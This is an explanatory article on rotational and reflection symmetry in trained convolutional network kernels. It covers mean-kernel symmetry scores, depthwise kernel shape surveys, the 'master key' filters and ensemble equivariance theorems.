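# Symmetry in learned convolutional filters and how topological analysis recovers it

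## What does it mean for learned filters to be symmetric?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, most often used for images, that slides small grids of numbers over its input. Training adjusts these numbers, called weights, in small steps until the network's answers on example images improve. One network holds thousands of these grids, and its design does not require them to be symmetric under rotation or mirror reflection. Researchers who inspect trained networks nevertheless report a good deal of symmetry. For example, the average grid in some layers looks nearly the same from every side, and some groups of artificial neurons respond to the same pattern at different angles. The word "symmetry" refers to several distinct claims in this literature, and evidence for one often does not support another.

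### Kernels, filters and channels

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values, say 0 for black and 1 for white. A kernel is a smaller k×k grid of weights, commonly 3×3. To apply it, the computer lays the kernel over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. It writes the sum into an output grid, moves the kernel along by one pixel and repeats. Machine-learning researchers call this operation convolution (mathematicians would call it cross-correlation) and the output grid a feature map.

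A simple kernel that detects edges is

$$E_0=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The sum is 3 over a patch whose left and middle columns are black and whose right column is white. It is 0 over a patch of uniform brightness, because the negative and positive weights cancel, and also 0 over a patch with a black top and a white bottom row. So $E_0$ responds to vertical boundaries with the dark side on the left, but not to horizontal boundaries.

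Real layers have many inputs and outputs. A colour image arrives as three grids (red, green and blue), called channels. A filter is a stack of kernels, one for each input channel. The layer adds their results to make a single output channel, which becomes an input channel for the next layer. A layer with c input channels and d filters therefore contains d × c kernels. Software stores them as one array of size [output channels, input channels, k, k], which *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) calls the "filter bank".

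The number of kernels grows quickly. The first layer of VGG16, a widely studied image classifier, has three input channels and 64 filters, so it has 192 kernels. In *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018) trained much smaller networks, one of which has 2,048 kernels in its second layer. They call a single kernel a "spatial filter", while other writers use "filter" for either a kernel or the whole stack. The distinction matters later because a statement can be true of single kernels but false of whole stacks.

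### The symmetries of a square grid

A symmetry of an object is a transformation that leaves the object unchanged. Applying one symmetry after another gives a symmetry, each symmetry has an inverse that undoes it, and doing nothing counts as a symmetry. A collection of transformations with these properties is a group. The most important group for square kernels is D4, the eight symmetries of a square: rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and reflections across the vertical axis, the horizontal axis and the two diagonals. Each one rearranges the nine weights of a 3×3 kernel among its cells. A 45-degree rotation would put some weights between cells and require interpolation, so D4 contains all the exact symmetries of such a grid.

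Turning the edge detector clockwise in steps of 90 degrees gives three more kernels:

$$E_{90}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1&-1\\0&0&0\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}\quad
E_{180}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\1&0&-1\\1&0&-1\end{pmatrix}\quad
E_{270}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\0&0&0\\-1&-1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The set of all transformed versions of an object is its orbit. D4 has eight transformations, but the orbit of $E_0$ has only the four members above, because swapping the top and bottom rows leaves $E_0$ unchanged and each of the other three reflections turns it into one of its rotated versions. The orbit of a spot detector, a kernel with a large positive weight in the centre and equal negative weights all around it, has one member.

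For functions, two more words are needed. Let $\Phi$ be a network layer, or a whole network, and let $T_g$ apply the transformation $g$ to an image $x$. The function is invariant if its output stays the same, $\Phi(T_g x)=\Phi(x)$. It is equivariant if its output changes in a matching way:

$$\Phi(T_g x)=T'_g\,\Phi(x)$$

Here $T'_g$ is the transformation of the output that corresponds to $g$. Invariance is the special case in which $T'_g$ does nothing. The textbook chapter *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* illustrates the difference with two tasks. A classifier that names the object in a photograph should usually give the same name when the object moves. A segmentation model labels every pixel, so its labels should move with the object.

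The equation is informative only if $T'_g$ is simple and fixed in advance. Otherwise, any layer that loses no information satisfies it, because $T'_g$ can undo the layer, transform the image, and apply the layer again. For rotations and reflections of an image, the natural choice of $T'_g$ is to rotate or reflect every feature map and then rearrange the channels.

### Four claims

With these terms the claims come apart. Let $T$ stand for any transformation in D4.

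(a) A single kernel is unchanged: $TK=K$.

(b) The mean kernel of a layer, the average of all its kernels, is unchanged: $TM=M$.

(c) The set of kernels contains the transformed copies of its members: if $K$ is in the layer, so is $TK$.

(d) The network's activations, the numbers in its feature maps, change predictably when the input is transformed: $\Phi(T_g x)=T'_g\,\Phi(x)$.

The edge detector fails (a) under a quarter turn, since $E_{90}$ has its negative weights along the top and $E_0$ has them down the left side. The set of four rotated detectors satisfies (c), because rotating or reflecting any member gives a member of the set. A set can therefore be symmetric even if none of its kernels is. But if every kernel in a layer is unchanged by D4, both the set and the mean are symmetric too.

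Symmetry of the set also carries over to the mean, provided that all versions of a kernel occur equally often. For kernels $K_1,\dots,K_n$ with mean $M$, the proof takes two lines:

$$TM=\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i TK_i \quad\text{($T$ only moves weights to new cells, so it passes through the sum)}$$

$$\phantom{TM}=\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i K_i=M \quad\text{($T$ only reorders the list of kernels)}$$

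A layer can contain every rotation of an edge detector and still have an asymmetric mean. With three copies of $E_0$ and one of each of the other three detectors, the mean is $\tfrac13E_0$, which is as asymmetric as $E_0$ itself. Differences in magnitude have the same effect. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson subtract each kernel's average weight and rescale the kernel to a standard magnitude before they look for structure, such as the loop of rotating edges known as the primary circle. Rescaling makes strong and faint kernels count equally, but strong ones contribute more to the mean kernel, so a set that looks evenly spread after rescaling can still have an asymmetric mean.

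The converse fails badly. Add 1 to every weight of $E_0$ and of $E_{180}$, and let a layer consist of just these two kernels:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&2\\0&1&2\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\2&1&0\\2&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Their mean is a grid of ones, which every element of D4 leaves unchanged. But both kernels change under a quarter turn, so (a) fails, and the layer has no kernel for horizontal edges, so (c) fails too. More generally, for any kernel $K$, however irregular, and any symmetric grid $S$, the pair $K$ and $2S-K$ has mean $S$. The mean of a collection of kernels can therefore be symmetric whenever their irregularities cancel, even if no single kernel is symmetric.

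This worry matters in practice because *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues, 2025) measures averages. It averages kernels over all input channels and all filters of a layer, then scores how little D4 changes the result. It reports that mean kernels in the inner layers tend to be symmetric, "unlike individual neurons". That is (b) without (a), and it leaves (c) open. The four unmodified edge detectors sum to zero in every cell, so their mean reveals little about them as a family. If a layer's edge detectors cancel out in this way, any pattern in its mean kernel must come from something else.

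### Why convolution respects shifts but not rotations

The remaining claim, (d), concerns what the layer does with an image. For one symmetry the architecture settles the matter. Write $f(y)$ for the brightness at pixel $y$, and the output at position $x$ is

$$[f\star K](x)=\sum_y f(y)\,K(y-x)$$

The kernel enters only through the offset $y-x$, the place of a pixel relative to the kernel's centre. Shift the image by $t$, and a change of variable gives

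$$\sum_y f(y-t)\,K(y-x)=\sum_y f(y)\,K\big(y-(x-t)\big)=[f\star K](x-t)$$

which is the old feature map, shifted by $t$. This holds for every kernel, trained or random, because the layer uses the same weights at every position. It holds for shifts by whole pixels and away from the image's borders, as Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, point out.

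A rotation, by contrast, turns the offsets too. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, derive what happens when $r$ rotates the image:

$$[(rf)\star K]=r\,\big[f\star(r^{-1}K)\big]$$

Filtering a rotated image is equivalent to filtering the original with the kernel rotated the opposite way, then rotating the result. If $r$ leaves the kernel unchanged, the feature map rotates with the image. An invariant kernel thus gives an equivariant feature map, not an invariant one. But $r$ does change the edge detector $E_0$, so after a quarter turn of the image, $E_0$ alone responds to boundaries that it previously missed.

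The four edge detectors together, however, still preserve the information. A clockwise quarter turn makes a vertical boundary horizontal and moves the response, rotated, from the channel of $E_0$ to the channel of $E_{90}$. The responses in the other channels each move on by one channel in the same way. So for a first layer with a single input channel, (c) with equal numbers of each copy does imply (d). Cohen and Welling note that if an ordinary network learns rotated copies of a filter, the stack of feature maps is equivariant although the individual maps are not.

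The layer needs four filters rather than two because most networks follow each convolution with a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. $E_{180}$ is $E_0$ with the signs reversed, so the output of a layer with only $E_0$ and $E_{90}$ already changes predictably under a quarter turn, with the two maps trading places and one changing sign. The ReLU does not preserve this sign change, as *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* notes of quarter turns in general, but it does preserve an exchange of channels. The pair also shows that a response can be equivariant in a wider sense than channel swapping even when the weights lack a full set of rotated copies.

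In deeper layers, rotating a filter means rotating its kernels and also changing which channel each kernel is applied to. Suppose the first layer has the four edge channels, and a filter in the second detects the top-left corner of a white square on black. Its $E_0$ kernel has a positive weight in the bottom middle cell, for the square's left side, and its $E_{90}$ kernel has one in the right middle cell, for the top side. To detect the top-right corner, both kernels must turn by 90 degrees and move to the next channel, so the $E_0$ kernel is applied to $E_{90}$ and the $E_{90}$ kernel to $E_{180}$. If the kernels turn but keep their old channels, the filter responds to a vertical edge on its left and a horizontal one below, which doesn't match any corner of the square.

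Networks with rotation built in make both changes by construction. In *A rotation-equivariant convolutional neural network model of primary visual cortex* (2018), the first layer learns 16 filters and makes eight rotated copies of each, for 128 feature maps. Later layers rotate their filters and also pass the input channels around in a cycle, so that each rotated filter receives the correspondingly rotated input. In symbols, if $K_{a\to b}$ is the kernel from channel $a$ to channel $b$, and $T$ also exchanges channels, the condition is

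$$T\,K_{a\to b}=K_{T(a)\to T(b)}$$

A layer that meets this condition for every pair of channels satisfies (c) with equal numbers, since $T$ only reorders its kernels, and therefore also satisfies (b). The converse does not hold, because randomly shuffling such a layer's kernels among the pairs of channels preserves the set of kernels and their mean but destroys the corner detectors. A method that uses only the average kernel or only the collection of kernels cannot detect this difference, so it cannot establish by itself that a network responds symmetrically.

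### What interpretability research hopes to gain

Interpretability research tries to work out what the internal parts of a trained network compute. This is hard in practice because there are so many parts, but symmetry could reduce the number that have to be understood separately. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) compare this to reading a program in which the same function has been pasted in many places. A reader who recognises the copies has to understand the function only once. Their main example is a family of ten curve detectors that are rotated versions of one another, connected by weights that approximately satisfy the condition above.

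Convolution already reduces the number of neurons to study. Olah and colleagues note that a convolutional network has one neuron where a biological visual system has tens of thousands of shifted copies of a feature. They hope that symmetry under rotation, scale and colour could reduce the number by another factor of ten in the early layers. An explanation of one neuron applies to its other copies only to the extent that their inputs match as well as their appearance. They acknowledge that finding the families takes considerable manual work, and that a single member may be wired slightly differently from the rest.

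## Do trained kernels become symmetric, one by one or on average?

The best-known evidence that training produces symmetry concerns the mean kernel, claim (b) above. Alsallakh and colleagues score a layer's mean kernel $K$ with

$$S(K)=1-\frac{1}{2\,|\mathcal T|}\sum_{T\in\mathcal T}\big\lVert T(\hat K)-\hat K\big\rVert_F,\qquad \hat K=\frac{K}{\lVert K\rVert_F}$$

Here $\mathcal T$ contains the seven elements of D4 other than the identity, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Dividing by the norm scales every grid to norm 1, so layers with large and small weights can be compared.

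### What the score gives on simple kernels

Two grids of length 1 are at distance 0 if they are equal, $\sqrt2$ if the products of their matching cells add up to zero, and 2 if one is the negative of the other. Swapping the top and bottom rows of the edge detector $E_0$ changes nothing, so that distance is 0. The half turn and the left-right reflection reverse its sign, for a distance of 2 each. The two quarter turns and the two diagonal reflections turn it into a horizontal edge, for a distance of $\sqrt2$ each. The seven distances add up to $4+4\sqrt2\approx9.66$, so the score is $1-9.66/14\approx0.31$.

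| Kernel | The seven distances | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Edge ($E_0$) | one 0, four 1.41, two 2 | 0.31 |
| Line (columns −1, 2, −1) | three 0, four 1.41 | 0.60 |
| Spot (centre against surround) | seven 0 | 1 |
| Random weights | about 1.3 for rotations, 1.1 for reflections | about 0.41 |
| Edge with an offset ($1+0.3\,E_0$ in every cell) | one 0, four 0.34, two 0.48 | 0.84 |

The random value is the average score for kernels with nine independent, normally distributed weights, and an edge detector scores below this. The random value is a better reference point than zero because a kernel's eight transformed versions cannot all be far from one another, which keeps every score above about 0.24.

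### Profiles of trained networks

A network's symmetry profile lists the score of each layer. Alsallakh and colleagues chart it for VGG-16 and Inception-V3, two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. In both, the first layer scores lower than the rest, and the scores tend to rise with depth, most clearly in networks of the VGG type. As a baseline, they also chart VGG-16 before training. Its profile lacks this pattern, so they conclude that the symmetry comes from training.

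The mathematics of the baseline supports them. The standard initialisation draws each weight independently from a distribution centred on zero. The average of many such kernels is also a grid of nine independent random numbers. These numbers are smaller, but the score does not depend on their size. An untrained mean kernel therefore scores about 0.41 on average, whether the layer has 192 kernels or a quarter of a million. Since averaging does not create symmetry, training must contribute something. But that contribution could be very slight and have little to do with the shapes of the kernels.

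### The offset problem

The argument in this subsection is analysis from the formula, not a published finding. The score does not subtract a kernel's average weight. Write the kernel as $K=aJ+A$, where $J$ is a grid of ones and the weights of $A$ add up to zero. Every transformation leaves $J$ alone, so only $A$ contributes to the distances, while both parts contribute to the norm:

$$1-S(K)=\frac{\lVert A\rVert}{\lVert K\rVert}\,\big(1-S(A)\big)$$

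A large offset $a$ makes the fraction small and pushes the score towards 1, whatever $A$ looks like. The last kernel in the table therefore scores 0.84, even though its pattern is exactly as asymmetric as that of $E_0$. Its columns are 0.7, 1 and 1.3, a left-to-right gradient.

Averaging makes the effect much stronger. Suppose the weights of a layer's $n$ kernels scatter independently around a common value $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging the kernels leaves $\mu$ unchanged but reduces the scatter to $\sigma/\sqrt n$. If $\mu$ is one fiftieth of $\sigma$, it is too small to notice in a single kernel. The mean of the 192 kernels in VGG-16's first layer would score about 0.43, hardly more than noise. The expected score rises to about 0.6 for the second layer, which has 4,096 kernels, and to about 0.94 for the late layers with 512 input and 512 output channels, which have 262,144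 kernels each. A tiny fixed offset can therefore produce scores that start low and rise in later layers, only because those layers contain more kernels.

Real kernels are not independent random grids, so this calculation shows only that an offset could produce such a profile. Some evidence suggests that the profile depends on more than the number of kernels. Alsallakh and colleagues find that VGG-16 has a different profile after training on a different task, and that scores in ResNets, a family of classifiers with shortcut connections, drop sharply at layers that skip positions. Averaging does not remove a lean that many kernels share, and such a lean lowers the score if it is large compared with the offset.

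A high score therefore shows that the mean kernel is nearly unchanged by D4, and that any asymmetry the kernels share is small compared with the rest of what they share. But it does not imply (a) or (c), or show that the mean kernel has a symmetric pattern, since a constant offset plus a weak gradient scores almost as well as a perfect spot.

A low score also has two possible explanations. The kernels may tend to be asymmetric in the same direction, or they may cancel each other almost completely, leaving a small remainder that the normalisation then scales up to full size.

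Three checks, none of which the paper reports, would separate these cases. The first is to subtract the average weight from the mean kernel before scoring it. The second is to compare the length of the mean kernel with that of a typical kernel in the layer. The third is to shuffle the weights within each kernel at random, average the kernels and score the result. Shuffling preserves each kernel's offset but destroys its spatial pattern, so if the shuffled layer scores as high as the real one, the offset is enough to explain the score.

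A constant offset is symmetric in the sense of (b), and it is useful because it responds to the overall brightness of a patch. But this symmetry is a much weaker property than the phrase "symmetric kernels" suggests.

### Even and odd parts of single kernels

For single kernels Frija-Altarac and Toews (2025), in *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification*, split each grid into two parts. The even part is the average of the kernel's eight transformed versions, and the odd part is the remainder:

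$$K_e=\tfrac18\sum_{T\in D4}TK,\qquad K_o=K-K_e,\qquad \lVert K\rVert^2=\lVert K_e\rVert^2+\lVert K_o\rVert^2$$

They call the squared length of a kernel its energy and write $\beta^2$ for the odd part's share of it. A kernel satisfies (a) exactly when $\beta^2=0$. Expanding the squares shows that $\beta^2$ depends on the same seven distances as the score above:

$$\beta^2=\tfrac1{16}\sum_{T\in\mathcal T}\lVert T(\hat K)-\hat K\rVert^2$$

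The edge detector has $\beta^2=1$, the spot has 0 and the line has 1/2. A half turn leaves the line unchanged, but part of it still counts as odd because "odd" covers everything that D4 as a whole does not preserve. A random 3×3 kernel has 2/3 on average, because the even part has only three of the nine free values (one for the centre, one for the four corners and one for the four side cells) and so gets a third of the energy.

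The split into even and odd parts also helps describe what a layer does. In a one-dimensional example from Frija-Altarac and Toews, applying the kernel [1, 1] and then a ReLU to a single bright pixel spreads it over two cells. With the kernel [−1, 1], the ReLU removes the negative half of the result, leaving one bright pixel shifted to the side. In general, even kernels spread activity without moving its centre of mass, while odd kernels followed by a ReLU usually move it. Frija-Altarac and Toews develop this into an analogy with energy and momentum in relativistic physics, but their measurements of trained weights do not depend on the analogy.

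For those measurements, they use the discrete cosine transform to write each 3×3 kernel as a weighted sum of nine fixed patterns. The three smoothest patterns are a constant grid and two gradients. At this size, the gradients equal $E_0$ and $E_{90}$ up to sign and scale. Before training, the energy is spread evenly across the nine patterns, so these three hold a third of it. After training on ImageNet, they hold 79% in VGG16 and 62% in ResNet50.

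The 3×3 kernels of ordinary convolutions become much smoother than chance, but this does not make them symmetric. The 79% combines the share of the constant grid, which is perfectly symmetric, with the shares of two gradients, which have no even part. A network could reach 79% with only flat kernels or with only edge detectors. The paper charts the nine shares separately but does not compute $\beta^2$ for whole layers, which would answer the question directly.

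Its training experiments indicate that a network needs both kinds. Frija-Altarac and Toews trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and allowed the kernels only some of the nine patterns. VGG16 reached 32.5% accuracy with constant kernels, which are perfectly symmetric, 66.6% when the two gradients were added, and 73.0% with all nine patterns. The smaller ResNet20 reached 43.0%, 62.8% and 68.1%. The constant grid is only one of the three dimensions of symmetric 3×3 kernels, so the experiment does not show how accurate a network with spot detectors would be. But it gives a good reason not to expect every kernel in a working network to be symmetric.

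### Recurring shapes in depthwise kernels

Single kernels show the clearest symmetry in depthwise convolutional layers, which apply one kernel to each channel and do not sum the results across channels. A pointwise convolution then mixes the channels at each position without using neighbouring pixels. An ordinary layer with 512 input and 512 output channels has 262,144 kernels, while a depthwise layer with 512 channels has 512. Many recent convolutional networks use this design, usually with 5×5 or 7×7 kernels.

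Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, collected more than a million trained kernels of each of these two sizes. They subtracted each kernel's average weight and scaled it to length 1, so the offset problem does not arise. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to reduce each kernel to a single number. Decoding 500 evenly spaced values of this number gave a spectrum of shapes, and they labelled its most common ranges by eye.

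Of the ten shapes that recur, four are symmetric under D4 in their ideal form: a bright spot with a dark surround (on-centre), its negative (off-centre), a bright cross and a dark cross. Another four are first derivatives, which detect edges. They form a horizontal pair and a vertical pair, each with opposite signs. The last two are second derivatives, which look like lines. The spots resemble a difference of two Gaussians, which neuroscientists have long used to model retinal cells.

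To count the kernels, Babaiee and colleagues compared each one with 10,000 decoded shapes and accepted the best match if it was close enough. The accepted share varies widely between networks:

| Network | Kernel size | Kernels matched |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 tiny | 7×7 | 97.3% |
| ConvNeXt tiny | 7×7 | 95.2% |
| MobileNetV3 large | 5×5 | 87.1% |
| HorNet tiny | 7×7 | 80.7% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 5×5 | 73.8% |
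| ConvMixer 768/32 | 7×7 | 56.7% |
| MogaNet xlarge | 7×7 | 55.3% |

These shares include matches with edge detectors, which are asymmetric, as well as spots, so they are not shares of symmetric kernels. Babaiee and colleagues chart how often each shape occurs among the 6,624 kernels of ConvNeXt V2 tiny, but don't give figures. On- and off-centre spots are the most frequent, followed by crosses, the four kinds of edge detector combined, and second derivatives. So in this network the symmetric shapes outnumber the asymmetric ones. Crosses become more common towards the end of the network and make up almost all of the common patterns in the last layer. EfficientNet-B4, with 49,632 depthwise kernels, also has more spots than any other shape, but far fewer crosses.

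The matching rule is also fairly loose. For 7×7 kernels it requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the decoded shape. A kernel that barely passes has about half of its energy ($0.7^2=0.49$) in that shape, and the rest can have any degree of asymmetry. For 5×5 kernels the threshold is 0.8, or 64% of the energy. The autoencoder also doesn't guarantee that a decoded "spot" is exactly symmetric. A distribution of $\beta^2$ over the same kernels would show directly how symmetric they are, without needing labels.

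There is a consistent exception in almost all the networks with 5×5 kernels, where Babaiee and colleagues found bright and dark squares that sit off-centre, towards the upper left or the lower right. In each network, the bright and dark squares are shifted towards the same corner. In EfficientNet-B4 they appear in one layer, and two new training runs from different random starting weights showed a similar trend. Babaiee and colleagues suspect that a larger central block does not fit well into a small grid with an odd number of cells.

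Training produces these shapes gradually. Babaiee and colleagues followed ConvMixer from the fifth to the fiftieth pass over the data and saw the share of recognisable kernels grow, with on-centre spots appearing first. The same network showed no clear patterns when trained on only ten ImageNet classes or on the small CIFAR-10 dataset, so the patterns also depend on the data.

Ordinary convolutions look quite different. Babaiee and colleagues inspected random kernels from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet and could see no structure in any model or layer, even though VGG's mean kernels score so high on symmetry. Patterns are hard to recognise by eye in a kernel of only nine weights. VGG16's kernels do have plenty of structure, since three smooth patterns hold 79% of their energy. Babaiee and colleagues also found that their autoencoder worked poorly on 3×3 kernels, so they used a simpler clustering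 method for the depthwise kernels of this size in MobileNetV3, which again gave spots and edge-like shapes.

Larger surveys of ordinary kernels exist, above all *CNN Filter DB* (2022) by Gavrikov and Keuper. According to Babaiee and colleagues, it assesses how the distribution of trained kernels shifts between datasets, tasks and architectures. Such a comparison does not show how many kernels are symmetric, because two networks can have the same distribution whether or not their kernels are symmetric.

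The design of the layers may explain the contrast. In ConvNeXt, the depthwise kernel is the only part of a block that combines neighbouring pixels, so one kernel does all the spatial filtering for its channel. In an ordinary layer, a stack of hundreds of kernels shares this filtering, and the stack may detect a clean shape even if none of its kernels shows one.

### The eight "master key" kernels

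The same group, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, later proposed in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* that depthwise kernels tend towards one general set of shapes regardless of dataset, task or architecture. They trained a ConvNeXt on the man-made objects in ImageNet, moved its depthwise kernels into a new network, froze them and trained the remaining weights on natural objects. Accuracy was 86.9%, the same as for a network that learned its own kernels. When they first shuffled the kernels at random across layers, it was still 86.2%. Shuffling does little harm here because the pointwise weights are trained afterwards and can adapt to whichever kernel a channel has. In a finished network, the pointwise weights are already fixed and could not adapt.

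Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) reduce the set further, to eight, in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*. They report that most trained kernels are close to $ax+b$, where $x$ is one of the eight and $a$ and $b$ are numbers. They also report that networks with only these eight, frozen from the start, exceed 80% accuracy on ImageNet. To find the eight, they replaced the kernels of ConvNeXt V2 tiny with candidates and removed the least important candidate at each step, and accuracy held until eight were left.

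Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, then measured them. They treated the absolute weights of each 7×7 kernel as a distribution of mass and computed its centre and its spread:

- Four kernels are one-sided differences, which compare a pixel with a neighbour on one side. Their centres of mass lie between 0.56 and 0.69 of a cell from the middle, one in each of the four directions.
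- Two are ordinary edge detectors, one horizontal and one vertical. They are centred to within a tenth of a cell, and their spread (measured as variance) is about twice as large in one direction as in the other.
- One sharpens the image, by subtracting a smoothed second derivative. It is centred, but its spread differs somewhat between the two directions (1.28 and 1.55).
- One is a Gaussian blob, with almost equal spreads of 2.38 and 2.36.

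So at most two of the eight shapes come close to satisfying (a). The share of kernels that do could differ, because the search selected shapes for their effect on accuracy, not their frequency, and a network may use the blob far more often than the rest.

The offset also appears in both symmetric kernels, whose background weights are well away from zero. This would distort their measured spreads, so Lindeberg and colleagues correct for it before they fit their models. They regard the background level as inessential because a layer's bias terms can compensate for it, but a bias can do so only partly. Adding a constant to a kernel adds a multiple of the patch's total brightness to the output, and this varies from place to place, whereas a bias is the same everywhere.

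Most of the six asymmetric kernels fail (a), but as a set they come close to satisfying (c) for the rotations and reflections of a square. The four one-sided differences are approximately quarter turns of one another, and so are the two edge detectors, if a kernel and its negative count as the same shape. The eight-kernel description counts them as the same because the factor $a$ can be negative.

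## Why does the symmetry appear, and what breaks it?

Alsallakh and colleagues look for the cause in the training data. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, CIFAR and Places365 (a collection of photographs of scenes) consistently have symmetric mean kernels, and rotating an image in these collections does not change its label. A photograph of a cat turned on its side, for example, still shows a cat. They suggest that symmetric kernels help with recognising objects and scenes, but might not help where rotation can change the label, as in reading letters.

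### Where the data explanation fails

Their own examples fit this explanation poorly. The last three rows of the table describe networks of the VGG type.

| Task | Does the label survive rotation? | Mean kernels after training |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and scenes | yes | symmetric |
| Counting heads | yes | not very symmetric |
| House-number digits | no | symmetric, except in a few layers |
| Sounds (Audio Set) | no | symmetric, except in the first layer |

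Turning a photograph does not change the number of heads in it, so the head counter should score high. House-number digits fail the condition because an upside-down 6 is a 9 and a mirrored 2 is not a digit. The audio network works on spectrograms, which plot sound by time and frequency, so a quarter turn would swap pitch and duration. Ignoring rotation would not help a network with either the digit or the audio task, yet the symmetry appears in both.

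Each of these three results comes from a single network, and the head counter is a model that another developer shared online. It may have been trained on less data or for less time than the others, and a network whose weights have moved little from their random starting values would score low on any task. The digit and audio results are harder to dismiss, but a constant offset, which raises the score regardless of what the images show, could produce both.

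Alsallakh and colleagues also cite the harmonic networks of Worrall and colleagues, which replace ordinary kernels with circular harmonics to build in rotation equivariance, and perform better as a result. But this supports equivariance, claim (d), and not symmetric kernels. A layer can be equivariant without a single symmetric kernel, as in the example of the four edge detectors, and many circular harmonics themselves change under a quarter turn.

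### An argument from how training works

Symmetric mean kernels could also appear without being useful. Suppose $T$ is any transformation in D4 that leaves the training data statistically unchanged, so that a transformed image appears with the same label as often as the original. Let $W$ be all the weights of a network, and $TW$ the weights after $T$ has transformed every kernel.

1. Transforming every kernel only transforms the feature maps. If $T$ acts on both the image and the kernels, each layer produces its old feature maps, transformed by $T$. The ReLU treats each pixel separately and so does not interfere. A classifier that finally averages each map over all positions gives its old answer: $\Phi_{TW}(Tx)=\Phi_W(x)$.
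2. $W$ and $TW$ have the same loss, the average error $\ell$ over the training data. Since $Tx$ is as likely as $x$, $L(TW)=\mathbb E\,\ell(\Phi_{TW}(x),y)=\mathbb E\,\ell(\Phi_{TW}(Tx),y)=\mathbb E\,\ell(\Phi_W(x),y)=L(W)$.
3. Training moves the weights down the slope of the loss. Because $T$ only moves weights to new cells, the slope at $TW$ is the transformed slope at $W$. So if training takes $W_0$ to $W_t$, it takes $TW_0$ to $TW_t$.
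4. The standard initialisation draws all the weights of a layer independently from one distribution, which makes $TW_0$ exactly as likely a start as $W_0$. Training is therefore as likely to end at $TW_t$ as at $W_t$.
5. If $W$ has the mean kernel $M$, then $TW$ has the mean kernel $TM$. Averaging over all random starts gives $\mathbb E[M]=\mathbb E[TM]=T\,\mathbb E[M]$.

The mean kernel over many training runs is thus exactly symmetric under $T$. The first four steps follow the proof in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024), which uses them to draw a conclusion about network outputs. The fifth step is a short corollary that the paper does not state.

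The fourth step also implies that $K$ and $TK$ occur equally often in a pool of kernels from many runs, so the pool satisfies (c) even if no single network does. But the argument gives no reason to expect (a), because a population of edge detectors pointing in all directions is consistent with every step.

### What the ensemble theorems assume

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks that start from different random weights. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved that this average can be exactly equivariant even though the individual networks are not. Their theorem assumes a finite group of transformations, a training set that contains every transformed copy of every example (full augmentation), a squared-error loss, infinitely wide layers and an average over all possible random starts. The result then holds throughout training and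 for every input, including images unlike any in the training set.

Infinite width matters to the proof because it makes training solvable on paper. In this limit, a fixed function $\Theta(x,x')$ describes how strongly a training step on the image $x'$ changes the output for the image $x$. (Its name is the neural tangent kernel, but it has nothing to do with k×k grids of weights.) After training for a time $t$ at learning rate $\eta$, the ensemble predicts

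$$\mu_t(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta\,\Theta(X,X)\,t}\big)\,Y$$

where $X$ is the list of training images and $Y$ the list of their labels. In the simplest case, a fully connected network with labels that $T$ does not change, $\Theta$ stays the same when $T$ transforms both of its inputs. Transforming $x$ then has the same effect as applying the inverse of $T$ to every training image. With full augmentation this only reorders the list, and each image has the same label as the one it replaces, so the prediction does not change.

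Gerken and Kessel tested how well this holds in real networks. They trained fully connected networks to predict the energy of a 5×5 grid of magnetic spins, which stays the same when the grid is rotated by a quarter turn. On inputs far from the training data, a single network's predictions varied between the four orientations by 82% of a typical energy, compared with about 0.8% for large ensembles of wide networks. They also trained convolutional networks on pictures of clothing in four orientations and tested them on handwritten digits. On average, a single network gave the same answer for 3.41 of the four orientations, and an ensemble of 100 networks did so for 3.85.

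*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* removes several of the assumptions. Its theorem holds for layers of any width, for other loss functions, and for ordinary training in small random batches with random transformations. The two main remaining conditions are that the initial weights have a symmetric distribution and that transforming any permitted set of weights gives another permitted set. The fixed operations between layers, such as the ReLU, must also commute with the transformation.

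The paper tests the second condition with three ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks, trained on handwritten digits rotated by random quarter turns. In one ensemble, the kernel cells that could hold weights formed a pattern that rotation preserves. In the other two, the pattern included corner cells that rotation moves to positions where weights weren't allowed. One of these two started with its corner weights at zero, so its initial distribution was still symmetric. The table shows how many of an image's four orientations, on average, received the same answer as the upright image.

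| Permitted cells | Digits | Unfamiliar photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 3.97 | 3.89 |
| Asymmetric, corners start at zero | 3.96 | 3.82 |
| Asymmetric, corners start at random | 3.91 | 3.66 |

An architecture that favours some directions therefore makes the ensemble less symmetric, though only slightly in this case. Even the symmetric ensemble falls short of 4, which the paper attributes mainly to the ensemble's finite size.

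### From many runs to one network

The argument only partly explains the symmetry profiles in the previous section, which belong to single networks. Its conclusion already holds before training. Averaged over all random starts, the untrained mean kernel is a grid of zeros, which is perfectly symmetric, yet single untrained networks have low symmetry scores. The argument therefore explains why training introduces no preferred direction, but not why the score rises.

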